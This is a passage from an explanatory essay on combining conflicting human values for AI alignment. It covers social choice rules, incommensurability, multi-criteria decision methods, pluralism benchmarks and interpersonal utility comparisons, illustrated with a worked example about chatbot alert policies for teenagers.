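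If the developer instead wants the worst-off group to find the system's action acceptable as often as possible, it has to choose the uniform policy, which gives each group's preferred action the same probability, 1/N. Drawing a group at random and following its wishes gives the same result, and no group could gain by lying about its preferences. The proposition then concerns fairness, because when groups reject everything but their own preferred action, treating them equally means the system sometimes does something unacceptable to each of them.

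The third proposition allows degrees of acceptability. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and all others a low score e, and it counts a policy as aligned if the expected score is at least t. Under the uniform policy, a group gets its favourite with probability 1/N and something else otherwise, so its expected score is

1/N + e(N − 1)/N = e + (1 − e)/N

This is below t when N is greater than (1 − e)/(t − e). If e is 0.2 and t is 0.5, the limit is about 2.7. Two groups would each get 0.6 and be satisfied, but three would each get 0.47, and the policy would be aligned with none of them. The limit depends heavily on how much the groups like each other's favourites. If e is 0.4, the policy fails once there are seven groups.

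The algebra is correct, but it applies to a policy that chooses at random between the groups' favourites. The assumption that every group gives a low score to everything except its favourite excludes compromises. If there were one more action that all the groups scored at 0.6, always taking it would satisfy all of them, however many there were. Habib and colleagues add that universal alignment is impossible even if only one group has such sharp preferences. That is wrong if the other groups accept that group's favourite, because the system can then always choose it.

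Their case is strongest where the groups have no acceptable action in common. Any single policy will then be unacceptable to at least one group, and more data or a larger model won't change that. Habib and colleagues recommend that developers test how their systems behave in such cases, for instance whether they keep violating the same minority's constraints. They also recommend asking people which answers they find acceptable, because a forced choice between two answers can't show that a person would accept both or neither.

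### Choosing a rule for its properties

Conitzer and colleagues take a more constructive view of the same theory. Developers already combine conflicting judgements when they train one model on many people's comparisons, and some standard methods implicitly use the Borda count. Social choice theory offers other rules, along with results about how each behaves. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking a panel to rank the answers to each prompt and combining the rankings by an explicit rule before training. They also suggest training a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, applying it to a representative sample of the population, and aggregating the predicted ratings.

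Which properties a rule for combining rankings should have depends on its use. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them. If the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Such duplicates are unlikely with restaurants, but a chatbot can easily produce two nearly identical answers. Near-copies should therefore not affect the result when ratings of answers are combined, but they can under the Borda count.

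These are proposals for research, and Conitzer and colleagues report no experiments on them. Predicted ratings could also misrepresent groups that supplied few of the training ratings. But the proposals make the choice of rule visible, so people can dispute it.

Arrow's conditions constrain a rule across all possible profiles, and none of them defines a fair outcome. The theorem therefore does not support the inference by Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, that no procedure for debate between AI agents can guarantee a fair outcome. In their own experiments, two agents negotiated over scarce hospital resources, and the agents' final allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither would have met alone.

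Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all five conditions for every set of rankings people might have. A company that has Ana, Ben and Cleo's grades can still report that alerting parents has the highest median grade. The report would be useful if the company also stated that the three had agreed on what the grades mean and that two of them would prefer no alerts.

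## Reporting several scores or the disagreement itself

A company could also publish Ana, Ben and Cleo's grades without combining them. Critics will say that somebody still has to make the hard decision of how much privacy to give up for safety. Some philosophers answer that no calculation could settle this, because privacy and safety have no common measure.

### Incommensurable values and parity

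Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that people have many ultimate aims, that these aims can conflict, and that no single scale grades them all. A society may have to give up some liberty for more equality, and it loses something real even if it chooses well. Berlin's denial of a common scale challenges the idea that alignment can be measured by degree. Conflict alone doesn't, because conflicting options can still share a scale. A shopper who can't afford both bread and wine can still compare them by price.

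Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) defines two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One of his examples is a choice between careers in law and music. Suppose someone thinks neither career is better. If the two were equally good, slightly higher pay in law would make law the better choice. Yet many people would find the choice just as hard after the raise, so the careers were not equally good. This small-improvement argument also applies to two alert rules if making one of them slightly more private doesn't settle which is better.

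Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepted the small-improvement argument but held that such options can still be compared. Mozart, in her example, is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented bad painter. Chang imagined a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She reasoned that if one painter in the series can be compared with Mozart, the next can be too, because the difference between them is so small. She concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She called this fourth relation parity.

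The argument about small steps resembles the paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of it. John Broome offered a rival explanation, that "more creative" is vague and it may be indeterminate which artist is more creative. Whether the values involve parity or vagueness, someone scoring norms can defend a range of weights, and a single figure would be more precise than the values themselves.

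A single choice reveals only a limit on how someone weighs two values, which weakens economists' natural reply that every choice reveals a trade-off. If a company alerts parents, we can infer that it gave safety at least some minimum weight, if it was using weights at all. We learn even less from someone who thinks two options are on a par and tosses a coin.

People who refuse to fix a rate of exchange between values can also end up worse off through a series of trades. Someone who considers two rules on a par might swap an improved version of the first for the second, then swap the second for the original version of the first. They can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After years of following this policy, they might well look like someone with fixed weights, but those weights would only summarise their choices and give no reason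 to think the choices correct.

### One table and three methods

Analysts can compare options in several ways without choosing one set of trade-offs. Suppose an evaluator scores five alert rules from 0 to 100 on three values. Under the fourth rule, each teenager names in advance an adult for the company to alert.

| | Privacy | Safety | Independence from parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 90 | 20 | 60 |
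| Parents | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Counsellor | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Named adult | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Police | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The Pareto front requires the fewest assumptions, because it excludes an option only if another is better on some value and worse on none. The counsellor scores higher than the police on all three values, so the front excludes the police and leaves four rules. This narrows the choice only slightly, and the front excludes even less as values are added, because an option that is uniquely best on a single value always stays.

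The front includes one rule, the named adult, that the additive model would never choose. The scores for no alerts, parents and counsellor average 56.7 on privacy and 53.3 on each of the other values, which is higher than the named adult's score on every value. So whatever the weights, at least one of those three rules has a higher total. But a group looking for a compromise might reasonably want the named adult, because its lowest score is 45, while each of the others has a score of 30 or less.

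Outranking methods compare options in pairs. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In its simplest form, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on values that together carry enough weight and is not too far behind on any single value. Suppose the three values have equal weight, and the evaluator requires 60% of the weight and vetoes any deficit of more than 50 points. No alerts beats parents on two of the three values, parents beats counsellor on two, and counsellor beats no alerts on two. This is the same cycle that Ana, Ben and Cleo produced by voting. However, the winner of each pair is 60 points behind on the remaining value, so the veto blocks all three results, leaving the three rules incomparable.

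All three outrank the named adult option, because each is better on two values and at most 30 points behind on the third. The weights act as votes. Against the named adult option, the parents option gets the full privacy vote for a 5-point lead, and the no alerts option gets the same vote for a 45-point lead. The size of a gap matters only when it is large enough to trigger the veto, and the evaluator has to choose that limit. With a limit of 70 points, the cycle comes back.

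PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, can take account of the size of each gap. In one simple version, the strength of a preference on a value is the lead divided by 100. The evaluator averages each rule's leads over all values and rivals to get a score for it, and does the same with its rivals' leads to get a score against it. For the four rules on the front, with equal weights, this gives:

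| | For | Against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Counsellor | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Parents | 0.15 | 0.19 | -0.04 |
| Named adult | 0.08 | 0.14 | -0.06 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one rule above another only if the first does at least as well in both of the first two columns and better in at least one. The no-alerts and counsellor rules both rank above the parents rule, but they are incomparable with each other because the no-alerts rule has both larger leads and larger deficits. PROMETHEE II ranks by the difference between the two columns, so the no-alerts and counsellor rules tie. If the no-alerts rule gained one more point on privacy, it would rank first under PROMETHEE II, but the two would still be incomparable under PROMETHEE I, as Raz would expect of incommensurable options. PROMETHEE I still involves trade-offs, though. If strengths grow in proportion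 to the gaps, the differences rank the rules exactly as a weighted sum would, and the weights again work as rates of exchange.

A third approach keeps the weighted sum but doesn't fix the weights. In 1998, Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen proposed a version that calculates the share of all possible weightings under which each option has the highest total. In the table, the parents option scores higher than no alerts only if safety has more than 0.4 of the weight, and higher than counsellor only if independence has less than 0.25. If every set of weights is equally likely, no alerts has the highest total in 40% of cases, counsellor in 36%, parents in 24% and the named adult in none.

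The shares are more useful when stakeholders can agree on some limits on the weights. If they all accept that safety deserves more than 0.4 of the weight, the "no alerts" option can't win, and the shares become 66% for "parents" and 34% for "counsellor". The stakeholders have then narrowed the dispute to how much independence matters, without having to agree on a number.

Such a share depends on how the values are scaled, so it is not the probability that a rule is right. If the evaluator rescales safety so that the worst rule scores 0 and the best scores 100, the shares with all weightings allowed change to 30% for no alerts, 34% for counsellor and 36% for parents, and a different rule leads. "All weights are equally likely" means something different on each scale, just as "equal weights" does.

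### Does acting bring the weights back?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a Pareto front only postpones the problem. Spizzirri grants that a front can represent several values without a common measure, but to act, an AI system must pick one point on it. Picking it by an implicit weighting brings the common measure back, and picking it arbitrarily means the choice no longer reflects anyone's values. Asking a human every time is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. Spizzirri adds that if Berlin is right, no correct weights exist.

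The claim about implicit weights is too strong. Choosing to alert parents implies only a range of weights, with safety above 0.4 and independence below 0.25. Choosing the named adult implies no weights, because no weighted sum selects it. Spizzirri could respond that this choice must follow another rule, such as raising the lowest score, and that applying this rule also requires comparing levels of privacy with levels of safety. That may be true of a machine following a formula, but it is less clearly true of parents and teenagers who settle on the named adult because each of them finds that option acceptable.

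Even if no set of weights is uniquely correct, some can still be worse than others. Someone who holds that privacy and safety have no common measure can still reject a rule that gives up a teenager's life to avoid a trivial intrusion. Raz holds that reasons often rule out some options and leave several that a person may choose without error. If a company has excluded the indefensible rules, an arbitrary choice among the rest is compatible with the values at stake. This doesn't justify picking at random from the whole front, which can include extreme options.

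People also don't have to judge every case. A panel can choose a rule once, let the company apply it to every conversation, and revise it a year later. Spizzirri considers a similar proposal, continual updating, and objects that the system still optimises towards a fixed target between updates. This objection seems to be about fixed rules more than plural values. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside monitoring, and an alert rule with regular review fits that description.

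Another proposal is to ask people how they want conflicts between values resolved. Spizzirri replies that they will disagree about this too, and so on without end. They might in principle, but people who disagree about abortion or taxes often accept the same election result, so the regress can stop where enough of them accept a procedure.

The objection is weaker against measurement than against action. An evaluator who reports the front doesn't have to pick a point on it. The company that picks one can't then present its choice as the result of a calculation, and critics can see what it gave up.

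### A score for the disagreement

Some researchers measure how much people disagree without first deciding which option is best. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model of public controversy to populations that can include humans and AI systems. Each agent holds at most one goal in each problem area, such as grocery shopping. Each pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Misalignment in an area is the average conflict between two different agents drawn at random.

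If all the goals exclude one another, this is simply the chance that two random members hold incompatible goals. For a population of n agents, of whom a hold one goal and b hold the other,

misalignment = 2ab / (n(n − 1))

With 100 people split 50 to 50, the score is 5,000/9,900, or about 0.51, and it approaches 0.5 as the population grows. A 90 to 10 split gives 0.18. With k equally popular goals in a large population, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, so a three-way split gives 0.67. Economists use the large-population version of this formula to measure how ethnically divided a country is.

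To cover several areas, Kierans and colleagues let each agent weight each area's importance from 0 to 1. For each area, they multiply the conflict between two agents by the geometric mean of their weights, then average over pairs and areas. The result is no longer a probability, but it takes some account of what people care about.

The first case study has three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. In grocery shopping, every pair has a conflict of 0.1. In household shopping, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to move inventory, and the recommender maximises the value of each order. The conflict there is 0.5 between the customer and the retailer, 0.9 between the customer and the recommender, and 0.3 between the retailer and the recommender. After weighting, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, with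 a mean of 0.26.

Most of the conflict over household goods involves the customer, which the mean doesn't show. The weighted conflict between customer and recommender is 0.70, compared with 0.25 between retailer and recommender.

The second case study covers self-driving cars and pedestrians in an emergency, with eight areas taken from the penalties in a driving simulator. Both sides want to avoid collisions and traffic violations, but the researchers assume the two sides may conflict over how to do so. Even with conflict set to its maximum, overall misalignment stays low, which Kierans and colleagues attribute to the many areas with low weights. If half the agents are cars, their weights give a score of about 0.35 for hitting a pedestrian but only 0.11 for all eight areas together. Adding more minor traffic rules would lower the score further without making anyone safer.

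Because the score uses the geometric mean of the two parties' weights, a teenager who gives privacy a weight of 1 and a company that gives it 0 have a misalignment of 0 on privacy. A company could therefore lower its score by ceasing to care about privacy. Kierans and colleagues chose this mean partly to reduce the score when one agent cares a lot about an area and another cares little. That makes sense for two neighbours with different hobbies, but much less when the indifferent party controls the other's data. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out power.

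The score also understates a minority's losses. If 10% of users want no alerts because their parents are violent, the score is 0.18, the same as for a 90 to 10 split over the colour of a button, provided everyone gives both issues full weight. A weight can't exceed 1, so the model can't represent stakes that are a hundred times higher for some people. Low misalignment also doesn't mean a goal is good, since a population that agreed on harming outsiders would score 0. The paper's proposal to let regulators require certain alignment scores would have to address these problems.

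*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) presents a tool that scores conflict between pairs of stakeholders to help engineers design systems that monitor people at work. Each stakeholder picks a value from a list of 56 that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged on a map, with compatible values close together and opposed values far apart. The conflict score is the distance between two choices, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When a factory tracks its workers' locations, a worker who picks freedom and a manager who picks authority score 0.55, among the highest quarter of possible scores. The manager and a product owner who picks health score about 0.27.

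Pfister and colleagues say the score is meant to show which conflicts need discussion first, not to resolve them. This limit is sensible because the map measures distances between words. If Ana and Ben both picked safety, they would score 0, even though they disagree about whether alerts make anyone safer.

### Pluralism as a target

Researchers have also tried to measure whether a chatbot fairly represents disagreement among its users. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced a distinction between three targets. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population do.

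A chatbot can succeed on one kind of pluralism and fail on another. Asked whether companies should alert parents, it might explain every position well but be unable to argue consistently for any of them. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add that a claim about pluralism must specify whose views count. They found no study that tested Overton pluralism separately for particular countries or social groups.

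Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test of the first target. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight language models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give its answer an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is

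coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

and a model's final score is the mean over questions. The models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have given 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it gave 0.69.

This measure counts a rare viewpoint as much as a common one. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, stricter laws (favoured by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters would raise the score to 0.66. With such weights, the models averaged 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical model that always covered only the largest group. Both versions involve a judgement about weights, because the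 unweighted score depends on how finely the researchers divide people into groups, much as splitting an objective changes its weight in a decision analysis.

Models with higher coverage also tended to seem more politically slanted to raters in another study. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was -0.41, but with only seven models, the pattern could easily be due to chance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) makes the related criticism that the score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though one group's view may put off another group. This is true of the definition, but the human ratings partly correct for it. If a group's rating fell below 4 because the answer gave its opponents too much room, the group would no longer count as covered.

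Small changes in the test can also matter. When an AI judge replaces the human raters, it estimates whether a whole answer represents a given person's view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead asks the judge whether the answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's view, which favours answers that list many positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions, and found that models covered fewer of those claims after a user revealed a belief.

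*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests steerable pluralism using 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who have chosen not to have children. A model reads 12 examples of how a community answers questions on a topic, then takes a multiple-choice test on what that community would say. Human experts matched the answer key 81% of the time, and the best of 13 models reached about 65%. GPT-4o wrote the answer key from samples of real comments. Four annotators who knew Reddit largely agreed with the key, but some of a model's errors may still be disagreements with GPT-4o rather than with the community.

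A model steered to represent a group may change its answers without getting closer to the group's opinions. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring the distance to the group's real opinions before and after steering. Suppose 60% of a group favours alerts, and a model favours them 90% of the time before steering and 30% after. The model's answers have changed a lot, but they are still 30 percentage points away from the group's. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) points out that even a good match doesn't show what else steering changed in the model, and calls for reporting more than one score.

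Steering can aim at a strength as well as a direction. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, ask models to express a value at a specified intensity, which requires a reliable way to score intensity. They first had several language models rate texts from -10 to 10 for how far each text supports a value. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed on the sign of the rating, meaning whether the text supported or opposed the value. Scores computed from rankings of the texts against one another reduced this to 29% and agreed better with human labels. Asking a language model directly for a degree of alignment between -1 and 1 may therefore be unreliable too.

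Tests of distributional pluralism compare two sets of percentages, often using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is 0.1. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model with this seemingly small distance has erased an answer that one person in ten gave. Comparing averages can also hide how divided people are. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) therefore reports the error in the spread of opinion separately from the error in the mean.

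*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests a method that has a language model write perspectives for people of different backgrounds and then combines the resulting predictions. The tests use GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results, and VITAL, a set of health questions. With four models, the method reduced the distance from human answers by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, without training on real opinion data. The distance was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is also 0 for a perfect match.

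The result of such a test depends on how researchers obtain the model's percentages. They can read the probabilities that the model gives to each answer option, or ask it to state the percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows that the two methods can differ even on which answer is most likely for the same group and question.

Because open-ended answers have no fixed options to count, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures the share of human responses that have at least one similar response from the model. On two creativity tasks and Harry Potter fan fiction, five open models covered between 35% and 47% of human responses on average, while an equally large second sample of people covered about 89%. The models missed unusual responses more often than typical ones. The tasks concern creative writing, not values, but the same method could show which moral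 views a model never expresses.

Whether a model should match a population's distribution of answers depends on its use. Matching suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but not a chatbot answering a suicidal teenager, who should not get bad advice one time in ten because a tenth of the population would give it.

A perfect match can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions correctly predicts 50% support overall, but its distance from each group is 0.6. Reporting a distance for each group would reveal the mistake, provided the survey reached enough people in each group to estimate its opinions.

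## Comparing strength of preference between people

An evaluator who reports a separate score for each stakeholder can let readers compare the scores. If she averages them, she makes the comparison herself, because a mean treats one stakeholder's 0.5 as equal to another's. Arrow doubted that such comparisons could mean anything, which is why his theorem uses only rankings. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called utility "a psychic magnitude" in one person's mind and saw no sense in adding it to another's.

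Yet people make such comparisons all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering that means comparing differences, because what matters is how much each friend would gain. Giving the ticket to whichever friend is having the worst year would require comparing levels.

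Suppose Ana and Ben score three norms for a chatbot, each on a scale of their own.

| | No alerts | Alert parents | Alert police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Alerting parents has a higher total than no alerts, 16 to 12, and a higher lowest score, 6 to 2. The comparison of totals depends on the size of each person's units. If Ana's units had been a third of the size, her scores would have been 30, 18 and 0, and no alerts would have had the higher total, 32 to 28. The worst-off rule, which compares lowest scores, depends on where each person's scale starts. If Ben had instead started counting at 100, alerting parents would still have the higher total, but Ana would have the lowest score under both norms, and no alerts would have the higher lowest score, 10 to 6.

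### Which comparisons each rule needs

*On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) treats conditions on an aggregation rule as limits on the information it may use. To apply this, an evaluator identifies which changes to people's scales would preserve all the meaningful information and requires the ranking of norms to stay the same after any such change. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) sets out the main cases. In the table, u is a person's score, a is any number and b is any positive number. A subscript i means the number can differ from person to person.

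| What is comparable between people | Permitted change of scale | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aᵢ + bᵢu | None that meets Arrow's other conditions |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | The worst-off rule and others that look at one position |
| Differences | aᵢ + bu | The sum, weighted or unweighted |
| Both | a + bu | The sum, the worst-off rule and some mixtures |

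The last column assumes that the rule meets Arrow's other conditions, restated for scores. If only differences are comparable, the rule must be a weighted sum, with equal weights if it treats everyone alike. If only levels are comparable, a rule that treats everyone alike must always use the score at the same position when scores are sorted, such as the lowest or the median. If the rule must also give people with lower scores at least as much weight as those with higher scores, only the worst-off rule remains.

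Comparing both levels and differences still doesn't allow every reasonable attitude to inequality. Suppose a group considers scores of 10 and 10 exactly as good as 8 and 14. Doubling all the scores and subtracting 10 is a permitted change of scale, and it turns these pairs into 10 and 10, and 6 and 18. The group must therefore consider those equally good too, even if it would want a larger total gain than this to accept the greater inequality. Nebel, in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that such constraints come from applying rules to bare numbers instead of quantities with units. Rewriting 2 metres as 200 centimetres changes the number but not the length, whereas 4 metres is a different length. If the same is true of well-being, a rule can respond to the size of an inequality, but applying it requires knowing how large a unit of well-being is.

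Even adding up people's scores can require information about options that nobody is choosing between. Suppose that moving from "parents" to "no alerts" would benefit Ana more than it would hurt Ben, and would hurt Ben more than it would hurt Cleo. This ordering doesn't show whether Ana's gain exceeds Ben's and Cleo's combined losses. Roberts shows that comparisons with a further option can settle the question by providing a common measure of the gain and losses. Summing the finished scores satisfies Arrow's independence condition, but other options may have helped to determine those scores.

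### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, offered an argument for adding that starts from choices under risk. It uses lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and makes three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. The ranking is complete and transitive, for example, and mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not reverse their order.
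- The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the same theory.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also finds it better, the group finds it better.

The theorem is that the group must then rank lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

group utility = (weight 1 × utility 1) + … + (weight n × utility n)

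The utilities come from people's attitudes to lotteries. Suppose Ana is indifferent between alerting parents for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of no alerts and a 40% chance of alerting the police. If her utility is 1 for no alerts and 0 for alerting the police, then it is 0.6 for alerting parents.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann might get an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two ways of using a coin toss:

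- Heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the other, it decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. If two coconuts count as 0 for the group, the value of the apple and strawberry together must equal the value of the apple with a coconut plus the value of the strawberry with a coconut.

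The theorem does not determine the weights. If giving both people a banana has a group utility of 1, Ann's weight is the group utility of giving her a banana and Bob a coconut, and Bob's weight is the group utility of the reverse. Suppose Ann's utility for the apple is 0.4 and Bob's for the strawberry is 0.7. With weights of 0.5 each, the group utility is 0.55, which is higher than the 0.50 from an allocation that gives Ann 0.6 and Bob 0.4. If Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, the second allocation is better, with a group utility of 0.56 compared with 0.46. Because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, one can always choose units that remove the weights from the formula, but the weights are then built into the units.

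One can also question the assumptions. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the coin toss that gives both people coconuts on tails, because the other toss always leaves exactly one of them with a coconut. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, also mentions Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's objection that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not. This objection applies to spurious unanimity, such as Ana and Ben's agreement about whose child should have alerts.

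### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up utilities derived from lotteries, which may not measure well-being. Ana's 0.6 for alerting parents could partly reflect caution. Perhaps alerting parents is only 40% of the way from her worst outcome to her best in well-being, but she dislikes gambling and would want a 60% chance of the best outcome before giving up a guaranteed result.

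The difference between lottery utility and well-being can change which outcome is best. Suppose each person's lottery utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with well-being of 4 each have less total well-being than two people with 0 and 9 (8 compared with 9), but more total utility (4 compared with 3). Someone who gives extra weight to the worse off could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions without wanting to maximise total well-being.

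Harsanyi replied that using these utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare was "camouflage" for utilitarianism. Greaves, who is more sympathetic to Harsanyi's position, argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Lotteries give such statements a definite meaning, so Harsanyi had not confused utility with another quantity people already had in mind. On this view, much of the dispute is about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead answer Sen by adding assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can have a utilitarian meaning. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not think the proposal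 answers the objection.

Greaves seems to have a strong reply to the claim that Harsanyi added up the wrong quantity, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. She accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. An evaluator could get precise utilities for Ana and Ben by asking them about lotteries and still not know how many of Ben's units equal one of Ana's.

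### Scaling everyone to the same range

The usual workaround is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ana's scores become 1 for no alerts, 0.6 for alerting parents and 0 for alerting police. Ben's become 0.2, 1 and 0. When their scores are added, alerting parents gets 1.6 and no alerts gets 1.2, so alerting parents ranks first.

Now suppose Ben thinks that alerting the police would be a disaster, and scores it -30 instead of 0. His scores now run from -30 to 10, so after scaling he gives 0.8 to no alerts, 1 to alerting parents and 0 to alerting the police. No alerts now beats alerting parents by 1.8 to 1.6, though neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about those two options and both still rank alerting the police last. Ben's range is four times as wide as before, so his preference for alerting parents over no alerts counts a quarter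 as much. Whoever draws up the list of options could exploit this by including one that Ben detests.

Other scalings have the same problem. Sen suggested an equally symmetrical alternative, which gives each person's worst option 0 and makes that person's scores add up to 1. Variance scaling divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out. The table shows the total for alerting parents minus the total for no alerts.

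| Scaling | Ben gives police 0 | Ben gives police -30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.40 | -0.20 |
| Equal budget | 0.42 | -0.14 |
| Equal variance | 0.88 | -0.51 |

The sizes aren't comparable between rows, but the winner changes in every row. All three scalings give a tie when Ben gives police -10. His scores are then twice Ana's, with the scores for "no alerts" and "parents" swapped.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) distinguishes three claims that someone might make by scaling. The first is that the difference between best and worst really is equally large for everyone. The second is that people's preferences differ in strength, but it would be unfair to let someone with extremely strong preferences dominate. The third is that there is no fact about how people's preferences compare, but a common scale is still useful for reaching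 an equitable agreement. The first claim seems hard to believe of Ana and Ben, since it implies that changing the list of options would change how strong their preferences are. The other two are more plausible, but they leave open what people should have an equal amount of.

Equal budgets disadvantage people who are easily pleased. Suppose Ana likes three of four norms equally and rejects the fourth, while Ben likes only the fourth. If each has one point to allocate, Ana gives a third of a point to each of her three norms, while Ben gives his whole point to the fourth and wins. Equal range and equal variance both give a tie. Max-mean scaling, one of the methods in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, has the opposite bias. It equalises the gap between a person's best option and their average, so it gives Ana three times as much influence as Ben.

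Scaling everyone's ratings to the same range gives more weight to people who rate most things at the extremes. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate ten norms. Ana considers five equally acceptable and five equally unacceptable. Ben considers one excellent, one terrible and eight exactly halfway between. If both sets of ratings are scaled to run from 0 to 1, Ana's step from unacceptable to acceptable counts 1, while Ben's step from a middling norm to the excellent one counts only 0.5. If the ratings are instead scaled to have a variance of 1, the steps count 2.0 and 2.2.

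*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favors equal variance for this sort of reason. It is mainly about a person unsure which moral theory is right, and the goal is to give equally credible theories an equal say. Giving stakeholders an equal say is at least as natural a goal. But if the evaluator scaled people's scores using only the alert norms, someone who cares very little about alerts would get as much say as a parent whose child is in danger.

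The paper therefore recommends scaling over all the options that someone might face in any decision. Ben's scale would then stay the same when the company added the police to its list, and some decisions could matter more to him than to Ana. But nobody can list all those options or say how likely each is. Scaling separately for each decision is easier, but it produces cycles. If people choose between two norms at a time, equal ranges give each person's preferred norm 1 and the other 0. Adding the scores is then the same as majority voting, so the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo produce the same cycle as before.

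### Whether people use rating scales alike

Surveys often avoid the problem of scaling by giving everyone the same scale and assuming that people use it the same way. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, asks whether one person's 6/10 is the same as another's.

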